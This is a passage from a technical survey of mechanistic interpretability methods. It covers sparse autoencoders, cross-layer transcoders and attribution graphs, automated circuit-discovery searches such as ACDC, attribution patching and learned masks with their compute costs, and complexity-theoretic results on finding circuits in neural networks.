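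Their alternative was to leave the model alone and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. Let **x** be the list of activations in an MLP layer. The SAE computes a strength for each feature *i* in its dictionary and then rebuilds **x** from the features:

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(Wₑ(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ)ᵢ

**x̂** = **b**_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ.

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, **b**_d and **b**ₑ are learned constants, and **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. An ideal SAE for the triangle would have a dictionary of three directions. Given the activations (−0.5, 0.87), it would give feature 2 a strength of 1 and the other two a strength of zero.

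A feature's direction has one entry for every neuron in the layer, so a feature is a weighted combination of neurons. In a layer of three neurons, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5 adds 3 to the first neuron's rebuilt activation and 4 to the second's. The layer Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, so each direction had 512 entries. A circuit containing ten such features could involve every neuron in the layer. The entries show how much the feature contributes to each neuron's activation, but not which of those neurons are necessary for the model's output.

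The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations from this one layer. They argue that a typical feature is easier to interpret than a neuron, but they found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working. They also describe feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. The number of features in a circuit therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

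### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of these learned features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then used gradients, one of the shortcuts that automated searches rely on, to estimate each feature's effect on the output, and kept the features with the largest effects. An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, so they added the leftover error to the graph as its own node. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

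They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "has" or "have" after a phrase like "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is one of the strongest results in favour of learned features, but the comparison has two problems.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node can carry far more information than one neuron, because it contains everything the SAE failed to explain at that point in the network. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuit's performance fell sharply.

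The other problem is that they call any single coordinate of the model's vectors a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates for meaningful units because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the activations there, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. The 1,500 figure is therefore weak evidence about neurons inside MLP layers. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

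Learned features also helped researchers edit models. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier largely learned to detect gender, so it identified the profession only 61.9% of the time on balanced data. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, without needing any examples of male nurses or female professors. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, compared with 75.5% in a version that removed neurons instead.

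### Attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, where an SAE only rebuilds activations. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output by way of a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as their own. In the notation of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the features at layer *l* and the predicted MLP output there are

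**a**ˡ = σ(W_encˡ **x**ˡ),  **ŷ**ˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_decᵏ→ˡ **a**ᵏ,

where **x**ˡ is the MLP layer's input, σ sets all but a few features to zero, and each W is a matrix of learned weights.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with the transcoder and draw the resulting replacement model's computation as an attribution graph. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, an error node for each layer and position, and the predicted token. To calculate the edges, they fix the attention patterns and remaining nonlinearities at their values on that prompt. Features then affect one another linearly, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. This extends the arithmetic that assigned credit between adjacent layers of InceptionV1 to a whole language model, as long as the nodes are features and the prompt stays the same.

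An attribution graph built from transcoders does not include the model's original neurons. An SAE trained on neuron activations gives a list of neurons for each feature, but a transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from its input without using the neurons. The graph can therefore give exact contributions within the replacement model without showing which of the original model's neurons contributed to the output.

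Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to those positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to explain attention patterns through features and include them in the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) still list fixed attention patterns as a limitation of the graphs made with *CLT-Forge*, their open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders.

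### How much the features leave unexplained

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of unexplained error. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. A score of 1 is best here, whereas 0 is best in the completeness test described earlier. The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node.

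Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best version scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, averaged over 100 prompts. About 38% of the influence on the predicted token therefore came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The two scores differ so much because small errors accumulate along a path. If every node took 10% of its input from errors, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path would be free of errors.

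These figures improve on the usual recipe for cross-layer transcoders, which scored 0.897 and 0.589 on the same prompts and used 452 active features per token instead of 360. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but those models are smaller, and Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts whose next word was easy to predict.

The transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues also left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The middle layers were the hardest, and a version with the same number of active features in every layer left over 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Letting the number vary lowered this by less than two percentage points. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained share by about 11% in relative terms. At that rate, halving the unexplained share would take a dictionary around 76 times as large, although this extrapolates far beyond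 the fourfold range of sizes they tested.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a graph shows the steps the model takes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that the penalty on active features encourages shortcuts. Suppose one layer of a model uses A to compute B, and a later layer uses B to compute C. A cross-layer feature that detects A can sometimes write C directly into the later layer's output, so the transcoder doesn't need an active feature for B. The output is right, but B is missing from the graph. Neither score would reveal this, because both count only influence from reconstruction errors. Lange and colleagues say they are still adding case studies, so it is unclear how often this happens in large models.

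### What a dictionary costs

Marks and colleagues called training the SAEs the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models. Cross-layer transcoders take even more compute to train, because they need a separate set of output weights from each layer to itself and to every later layer. For a 36-layer model, the transcoder has 666 output matrices, plus 36 to read the inputs. In Zhuo and colleagues' setup, with 32,768 features per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each matrix has about 134 million weights. The whole transcoder has about 94 billion, over eleven times as many as the model it is meant to explain.

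The training run covered 3.2 billion tokens. A more efficient way of handling inactive features cut the time for one training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. If each step covers 8,192 tokens, a full run takes about 39 hours at the faster speed and 111 hours at the slower one. Researchers usually need more time than this because they have to repeat the training with different penalties until the number of active features is right.

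Smaller models require much less compute. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU. They used only 300 million tokens, but the stored activations took up about 20 terabytes before compression. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used 100 million tokens for GPT-2 small.

Researchers can also share trained dictionaries. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, lists openly available cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, so someone who studies that model can start tracing circuits without training anything. If a model has no published dictionary, researchers have to do all the training themselves before they can trace a circuit this way.

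### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. A different prompt activates different features and changes the attention patterns, so each prompt needs its own graph. With 360 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 7,200 active features before pruning, plus 720 error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues considered 100 prompts a substantial evaluation because of the computing needed to build and score each graph. To generalise from one graph to a behaviour, researchers have to compare many graphs, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit of heads describes an average over a family of sentences.

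People then have to interpret the nodes. Draye and colleagues note that graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features appear in several layers. Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs more compact, but their dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B still contains over a million features. Draye and colleagues' library can use a language model to describe each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. This saves a lot of labour, but looking at the strongest activations also made polysemantic neurons seem simpler than they are.

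Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until their circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" was small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and an understandable structure. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promoted the matching verb. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance.

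## Searching for circuits automatically, and what each search costs, 2023–2026

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit of 26 heads by hand, deciding after each experiment where to look next. Much of that work is repetitive enough to automate. Since 2023 researchers have published a series of automatic search methods, which mostly trade off the number of model runs against the accuracy of the result. Some patch every connection in turn, some use gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, and others train a score for each connection.

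### ACDC: one patched run per edge

Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their account, researchers looking for a circuit first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of success. They then choose the units of the graph and patch until only the necessary connections remain. ACDC automates the patching, but a person still writes the prompts, picks the units and works out what the resulting circuit does.

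The search needs a set of original prompts, a matching set of altered prompts on which the behaviour is absent, and a threshold τ. It runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store all the activations.
2. Start with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Take the edges into that node one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers. Replace the signal on the edge with its stored value and run the model on the original prompts.
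4. If the predictions get worse by less than τ, leave the edge patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no nodes remain.

ACDC normally measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). The sum runs over the vocabulary, with *p* as the full model's probability for a token and *q* as the patched model's, and it is zero when the two agree everywhere. Write G for the full model, H for the current graph and H′ for the graph without the edge under test. The edge goes if

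D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.10. If removing an edge would raise the divergence to 0.12, the search removes it and measures the next edge's effect from 0.12. If removing that next edge would raise the divergence to 0.20, the search keeps it, because the increase of 0.08 exceeds τ. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, which can grow well beyond τ over thousands of removals.

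ACDC's main result is on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On indirect object identification, a run with 50 prompts took eight minutes on one A100 GPU and found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

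The greater-than result came from a single threshold and a different measure, the difference in probability between the right and wrong years. To judge the search over many thresholds, Conmy and colleagues plotted the share of true edges it found against the share of false edges it included, and measured the area under the curve. A perfect search scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5, although their way of joining the points slightly understates the area. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the probability difference, the measure behind the 68 edges. On indirect object identification, the area fell from 0.869 to 0.589 when they switched from KL divergence to the logit difference. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't draw this curve, so the 68 edges show what ACDC can do at a good setting rather than what to expect from it on a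 new task.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. Searches that maximised the logit difference never found the negative name movers. Searches with KL divergence found them only at very low thresholds, where the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of those extra heads may belong in the circuit, since the manual circuits used for comparison are incomplete.

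### From 32,000 edges to 600 million

The 32,000 edges connect attention heads and whole MLP layers. ACDC can also search a finer graph. Conmy and colleagues ran it on single neurons in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and it recovered both circuits exactly. The number of edges is the obstacle to doing the same in GPT-2 small.

GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons. There are 66 ways to choose two different layers and 3,072² pairs of neurons for each choice, which makes about 6.2 × 10⁸ pairs. Assume that a computer manages 1,000 runs a second, with one run per edge:

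| Graph of GPT-2 small | Runs per test prompt | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between heads and MLP layers | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| Single neurons, without edges | 36,864 | 37 seconds |
| Edges between neurons in different layers | 6.2 × 10⁸ | about a week |

This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it ignores token positions. If the search treats the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, a 20-token prompt has 20 times as many direct connections between neurons, and the search takes 20 weeks instead of one. Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, has about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons, which would take over three years to search at the same speed, and a larger model would run more slowly.

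The table also shows that testing every neuron in GPT-2 small once takes no more compute than running ACDC on the coarse graph. An exhaustive search becomes impractical when it also has to test the connections between neurons, which a circuit needs to show how the neurons work together.

### Attribution patching: every edge from one gradient

Patching an edge asks how the output would change if one signal had a different value. Calculus gives an approximate answer without the extra run. Let *h* be a unit's activation on the original prompt, *h′* its activation on the altered prompt, and *L* the measure of the behaviour, regarded as a function of that activation. If *L* is close to a straight line between the two values, then

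L(h′) − L(h) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂L/∂h,

where the gradient ∂L/∂h is the slope of *L* at the original activation. If the activation falls from 2 to 1.5 and the slope is 3, patching should lower *L* by about 1.5. This estimate is known as attribution patching.

It is cheap because the units share the work. One forward pass on the altered prompt supplies every *h′*, one forward pass on the original prompt supplies every *h*, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. An edge from unit *u* to a later unit *v* needs nothing more. Since *u* adds its output to the residual stream and *v* reads from that stream, the effect of patching the edge is approximately

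(h′ᵤ − hᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v).

Syed, Rager and Conmy applied this to whole graphs in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Conmy and colleagues describe the results as very effective.

Scoring the neuron pairs in GPT-2 small takes three passes instead of 6.2 × 10⁸ runs. The computer still has to combine the numbers for each pair, but a GPU can finish these multiplications in seconds, and the scores take up about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Since gradient methods became available, computing requirements have not been a good reason to leave neurons out on a model of this size, though it is still uncertain whether the scores are right.

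### Saturation, and the repair by integrated gradients

The straight-line assumption fails badly when a later part of the network has saturated, meaning that more input no longer changes its output. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If *x* is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching *x* lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the unit is responsible for the entire output. But at *x* = 2 the slope is zero. Attribution patching multiplies a difference of −2 by a slope of 0 and gives the unit no credit. Taking the slope at the altered prompt doesn't help much, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate comes out twice as large as the true effect.

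Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole route between the two prompts. With *m* steps, the model's input at step *i* is a blend of the original input **b** and the altered input **s**, and the score of a unit is

x⁽ⁱ⁾ = (i/m) **b** + (1 − i/m) **s**

score = (h(**b**) − h(**s**)) · (1/m) Σᵢ ∂L/∂h at x⁽ⁱ⁾.

Combining this with edge attribution patching gives EAP-IG. If *x* itself is the input in the example above, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps the score is 0.96, and it approaches the true value of 1 as the steps get smaller.

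The same averaging helps with the two neurons that cover for each other. If *x* is replaced by A + B, and both neurons go from 0 on the altered prompt to 1 on the original one, the slope is 1 over the first half of the route, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half. Each neuron gets a credit of one half, the same as its Shapley value. An AND gate, ReLU(A + B − 1), gives the same split, so this score can't distinguish the two cases either.

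The guarantee is weaker in a real network than in these examples. The blending happens at the model's input, and activations deep inside the model don't move in a straight line as the input changes, so the scores for internal units may not add up to the total effect. Each step also needs its own forward and backward pass, so EAP-IG takes roughly *m* times as much compute as attribution patching. Relevance patching addresses the same problem by changing the rules of the backward pass.

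### Passes against circuit size on one graph

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compared ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small while testing a third approach. Both methods start from scratch for each behaviour, so Khadka tested whether a program could learn to search once and reuse the skill. The program's policy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gets a reward for good outcomes. At each step, the policy takes the remaining graph as input and can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge out of one component, or stop. The reward grows as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut. Evaluating a cut of 30 edges takes one run of the model, whereas ACDC would need 30.

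Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of indirect object identification, greater-than and completing the documentation of a Python function, and then tried it on seven others. The table shows four of the ten comparisons, with a target faithfulness of 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (passes) | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
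| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | 3,000, just short of target | 290 (2,446) |
| Capital of a country | 113 (5,171), faithfulness 0.72 | 3,000, just short of target | 650 (2,364), faithfulness 0.89 |

Once EAP-IG has scored the edges, choosing among them takes no further runs. EAP-IG works very well when a behaviour depends on a few strong connections. For more diffuse behaviours, it needs most of the 3,000 edges that Khadka allowed, whereas ACDC usually finds a circuit several times smaller. None of the three methods guarantees the smallest circuit, which is computationally hard to find in the worst case.

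The policy's circuits offer some evidence about why gradient scores fall short. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept were ranked too low by EAP-IG to be included in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. Deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka also notes that the original analysis of EAP-IG found only a weak correlation between an edge's score and the effect of patching it. The scores may therefore mislead neuron-level work, where patching every edge to check them is infeasible.

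At present, the policy does not reduce total computing. Training it took about 600,000 passes. For the seven new behaviours, each circuit in Khadka's comparison also needed a further round of training of about 40,000 passes, which the table's pass counts leave out. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per behaviour, so with the extra round the policy always uses more. Without it, the policy saves around 5,800 passes per behaviour and would make up for its initial training after about a hundred behaviours. But its circuits are then larger, and at least four of the seven fell short of 0.9. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can transfer to new behaviours, not that it saves computing overall.

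The policy also depends on EAP-IG to first cut the graph from 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. Khadka had to exclude induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidates. A graph of heads and MLP layers was already too large for induction, so a graph of single neurons would be far too large for this approach.

### Learned masks

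Instead of cutting edges one by one, a search can give every edge a dial and turn all the dials together. For each edge *e*, the dial *zₑ* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the original signal gets through:

signal = zₑ · (original value) + (1 − zₑ) · (value on the altered prompt).

Gradient descent then looks for settings that minimise

D(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σₑ zₑ.

The first term keeps the predictions close to the full model's, and the second pushes dials towards zero, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the search rounds every dial to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Because the search optimises the predictions of the whole masked model, it can account for the combined effects of edges, which scoring each edge separately can't.

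Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which learns a setting for each component instead of each edge. With KL divergence, it scored a little below ACDC on the area measure, at 0.806 on greater-than and 0.823 on indirect object identification. It was less sensitive than ACDC to the choice of metric. With probability difference on greater-than, it scored 0.812 and ACDC scored 0.461. In an induction test on a two-layer model, ACDC recovered slightly more of the predictions per edge for circuits of more than 20 edges.

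They also shuffled the weights of a trained model so that it no longer performed the task, then ran the searches on the shuffled copy. A search that still finds a "circuit" there is creating the behaviour by its choice of edges. Subnetwork Probing did this to some extent, and ACDC did it much less. A mask's flexibility helps it find combinations, including ones that the model doesn't use.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues published in 2024, puts a dial on each edge. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that it has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about a hundred times as large as GPT-2 small. This kind of search can therefore work on large models, but a fine graph is harder because each candidate edge needs its own dial. The neuron pairs of GPT-2 small would need 620 million dials, about five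 times the number of weights in the model.

### One ranking for every circuit size

Mask training is unstable and needs careful tuning. Each value of λ also gives a circuit of only one size, so a researcher who wants several sizes has to train several masks. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) remove the λ term and learn a single ranking that works for all sizes.

Each unit has a score *s*, which starts at zero. At every training step the program draws a random budget *k* and turns the scores into dials by

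z = σ(s + cₖ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the program chooses cₖ so that the dials add up to *k*. It runs the model with these dials, measures how well the original behaviour survives and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. With three units scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives dials of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every dial rises with the budget, so smaller circuits sit inside larger ones like the Russian dolls of the name.

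Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are a version of integrated gradients with the average subtracted. Further training can correct errors that a fixed formula would leave in place.

They tested Matryoshka attribution on MIB, Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has twelve model-task pairs. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the units, measures their faithfulness by the logit difference, and takes the area under the faithfulness curve. When the paper appeared, Matryoshka attribution led the public ranking with an average of 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

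A faithful copy of the model would score about 1 on this scale. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does, so they don't reproduce its behaviour. This is presumably because they leave out components that oppose the right answer. The measure also gives half of its weight to circuits with more than half of the units, which are too large to be worth reading.

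Arora and colleagues point out both flaws and add a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer. They average it across circuit sizes so that sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 10% to 100%. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution mostly loses its lead, beating integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and coming close behind for others. If training draws small budgets more often, Matryoshka attribution wins on compactness but scores lower on the original measure. Integrated gradients, which needs no training, therefore remains competitive for small circuits.

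In these experiments, the researchers also scored every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at every token position, using 5,000 training steps. A 20-token prompt has about 9 million of these nodes, and patching each one separately would take a run per node. The researchers found that the weaker gradient methods give similar results to Matryoshka attribution for attention heads but different results for MLP layers, so the choice of method matters most in the layers that contain the neurons. The neuron ranking does not include edges between neurons.

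### Searches that only record activations

All the methods so far change something inside the model or calculate what a change would do. Yin and colleagues avoid both in CircuitLasso, which records activations on many prompts and looks for statistical dependence. It predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. The weights that survive become the edges. In matrix form, with **X** for the recorded activations and A for the weights, it minimises

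‖**X** − Aᵀ**X**‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

and allows only connections that run forward through the network.

With *M* prompts, *L* places in the network and *d* activations at each place, the regression costs on the order of

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε),

where ε is the error at which the calculation may stop. EAP-IG instead pays for passes through the model, which become more expensive as prompts get longer. For prompts much shorter than *d* tokens, Yin and colleagues show that CircuitLasso is cheaper when the number of tokens exceeds

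L(L − 1) / (24 S (2 + f) √ε).

Here *S* is the number of blocks and *f* is the width of the MLP layer relative to the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, *S* is 12 and *f* is 4. With one attention output and one MLP output per block, *L* is 24, and at an ε of 0.0001 the break-even prompt length is about 32 tokens. Doubling *L* roughly quadruples that length. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores constant factors. It also counts only one backward pass per prompt for EAP-IG, although integrated gradients take one for each of *m* steps. If all *m* passes were counted, CircuitLasso would start to need less compute than EAP-IG at prompts about *m* times shorter.

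Yin and colleagues measured CircuitLasso's speed on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow given programs, so their circuits are known. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case on average, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG. Its circuits had an average of 3.16 wrong or missing edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG. Yin and colleagues describe CircuitLasso as more efficient at equal accuracy.

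CircuitLasso and EAP-IG are equally accurate, but neither is highly accurate. In the 16 synthetic cases, the true circuits have 3.3 edges on average. CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.9 of these edges and EAP-IG missed 1.65, so both missed at least half. An answer that named no edges would make 3.3 errors on average, and CircuitLasso made 2.3. Both methods did worst on a circuit of eight edges, with eleven errors each. It is hard to be confident in either method on a real language model, where nobody knows the true circuit.

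Yin and colleagues say they find circuits on neurons as well as on learned features, but like Marks and colleagues, they use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output. Their method, CircuitLasso, saves more time on learned features. When they repeated the earlier experiment on professions and gender with Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the older method. Neither figure includes the time a person needed to read the selected features and decide which concerned gender. CircuitLasso selected 59 features and the older method 71, so the faster search saved little of that time.

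Dependence between activations is also weaker evidence than an intervention. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself". The authors call the link spurious and suspect the two features simply occur in the same sentences.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) also search without gradients, to steer a model away from behaviours such as writing toxic or flattering text. They connect two features in neighbouring recorded layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions in the residual stream are similar. They then keep the connections that appear more often on prompts with the behaviour than on prompts without it. Comparing every feature in one layer with every feature in the next means checking N² pairs, where *N* is the number of features per layer, or about 270 million pairs for a dictionary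 of 16,384. But only a few features are active on any one prompt. If 100 are active in each layer, there are 10,000 pairs to check.

This accounting leaves out the step that takes the most compute, training the sparse autoencoders. Saadatinia and colleagues call the method "training-free" because they use sparse autoencoders that others have trained and published. They say that their two criteria only approximate causal influence. Their evidence comes from steering the model with the selected features, which tests the features as a group and not the individual connections.

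The table summarises the searches. In the pass counts, *m* is the number of steps in integrated gradients.

| Method | Units in the main experiments | Passes needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges between heads and MLP layers | About one forward pass per edge tested; 3,401 to 19,940 per behaviour in Khadka's runs | Results depend heavily on the threshold and the measure |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Two forward and one backward per pair of prompts | Can give zero credit to important units when later ones are saturated |
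| EAP-IG | Edges between heads and MLP layers | About *m* forward and *m* backward per pair of prompts | Large circuits for diffuse behaviours; scores match real patching only weakly |
| Learned masks, including Edge Pruning | Components or edges | One forward and one backward per training step, with a new training run for each circuit size | Unstable training; one dial per candidate edge |
| Matryoshka attribution | Heads, MLP layers, edges, neurons and learned features | One forward and one backward per training step; 5,000 steps in the neuron tests | Neuron rankings contain no edges; its benchmark lead rewards overshooting the model |
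| MechRL | Edges between heads and MLP layers | About 2,500 forward per behaviour, after 600,000 for training | Larger circuits than ACDC; relies on EAP-IG to narrow the search |
| CircuitLasso | Coordinates of layer outputs; learned features | One forward per prompt, then a regression | Finds correlations; missed over half of the true edges in synthetic tests |
| CircuitSteer | Learned features | Forward passes only | Needs trained autoencoders; does not test single connections |

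## How hard circuit discovery is in principle, 2024–2026

None of the automatic searches is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. A better algorithm might fix this, or the problem itself might make that impossible. Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires by any method, gives part of the answer.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, which here is the number of neurons, *n*. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For 100 neurons, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while trying every subset takes 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰.

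The class NP contains the problems for which one can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, even if finding the answer takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if some quantity *k*, such as the number of neurons in the circuit, stays small. If an algorithm takes 2ᵏ · *n* steps, where *n* is the number of neurons in the model, it would need about 470 million steps to find a ten-neuron circuit among the 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. If a problem is W[1]-hard for *k*, no algorithm can keep the power of *n* fixed as *k* grows, assuming another widely held conjecture. Trying every set of ten neurons in that model would take about 10⁵⁰ tests.

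A researcher might also settle for a circuit close in size to the smallest. A problem is hard to approximate if no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding such a circuit, for instance one at most 5% larger than the smallest.

All of these results concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every instance, but an algorithm may still be fast on most instances, or on all the ones people care about. Satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, is NP-complete, yet software often solves practical instances quickly. Measured runtimes cover only the networks tested, and the same search may take much longer on another network.

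### Questions about circuits, and how hard each one is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned the informal aims of circuit research into precise problems in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of ordinary neurons without attention, and treated each neuron as a unit. Most of the problems have a local version, which concerns the network's behaviour on known inputs, and a global version, which concerns its behaviour on every possible input.

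| Problem | What the search has to find or decide | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most *u* neurons that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | At most *u* neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
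| Patching | At most *k* neurons whose activations, copied from another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | At most *k* neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits there are | #P-complete | #P-hard |
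| Gnostic neurons | At least *k* neurons that fire strongly on one set of inputs and weakly on another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit, plus one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Open |

The coNP problems are NP problems with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged, and are equally intractable. The #P problems require counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one.

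Theorists believe the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Checking a local sufficient circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the network. Checking a global one means comparing the two on every possible input, which is over a billion combinations for a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs. Researchers can also translate the local problem efficiently into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, but they can't expect to do that for the global problem.

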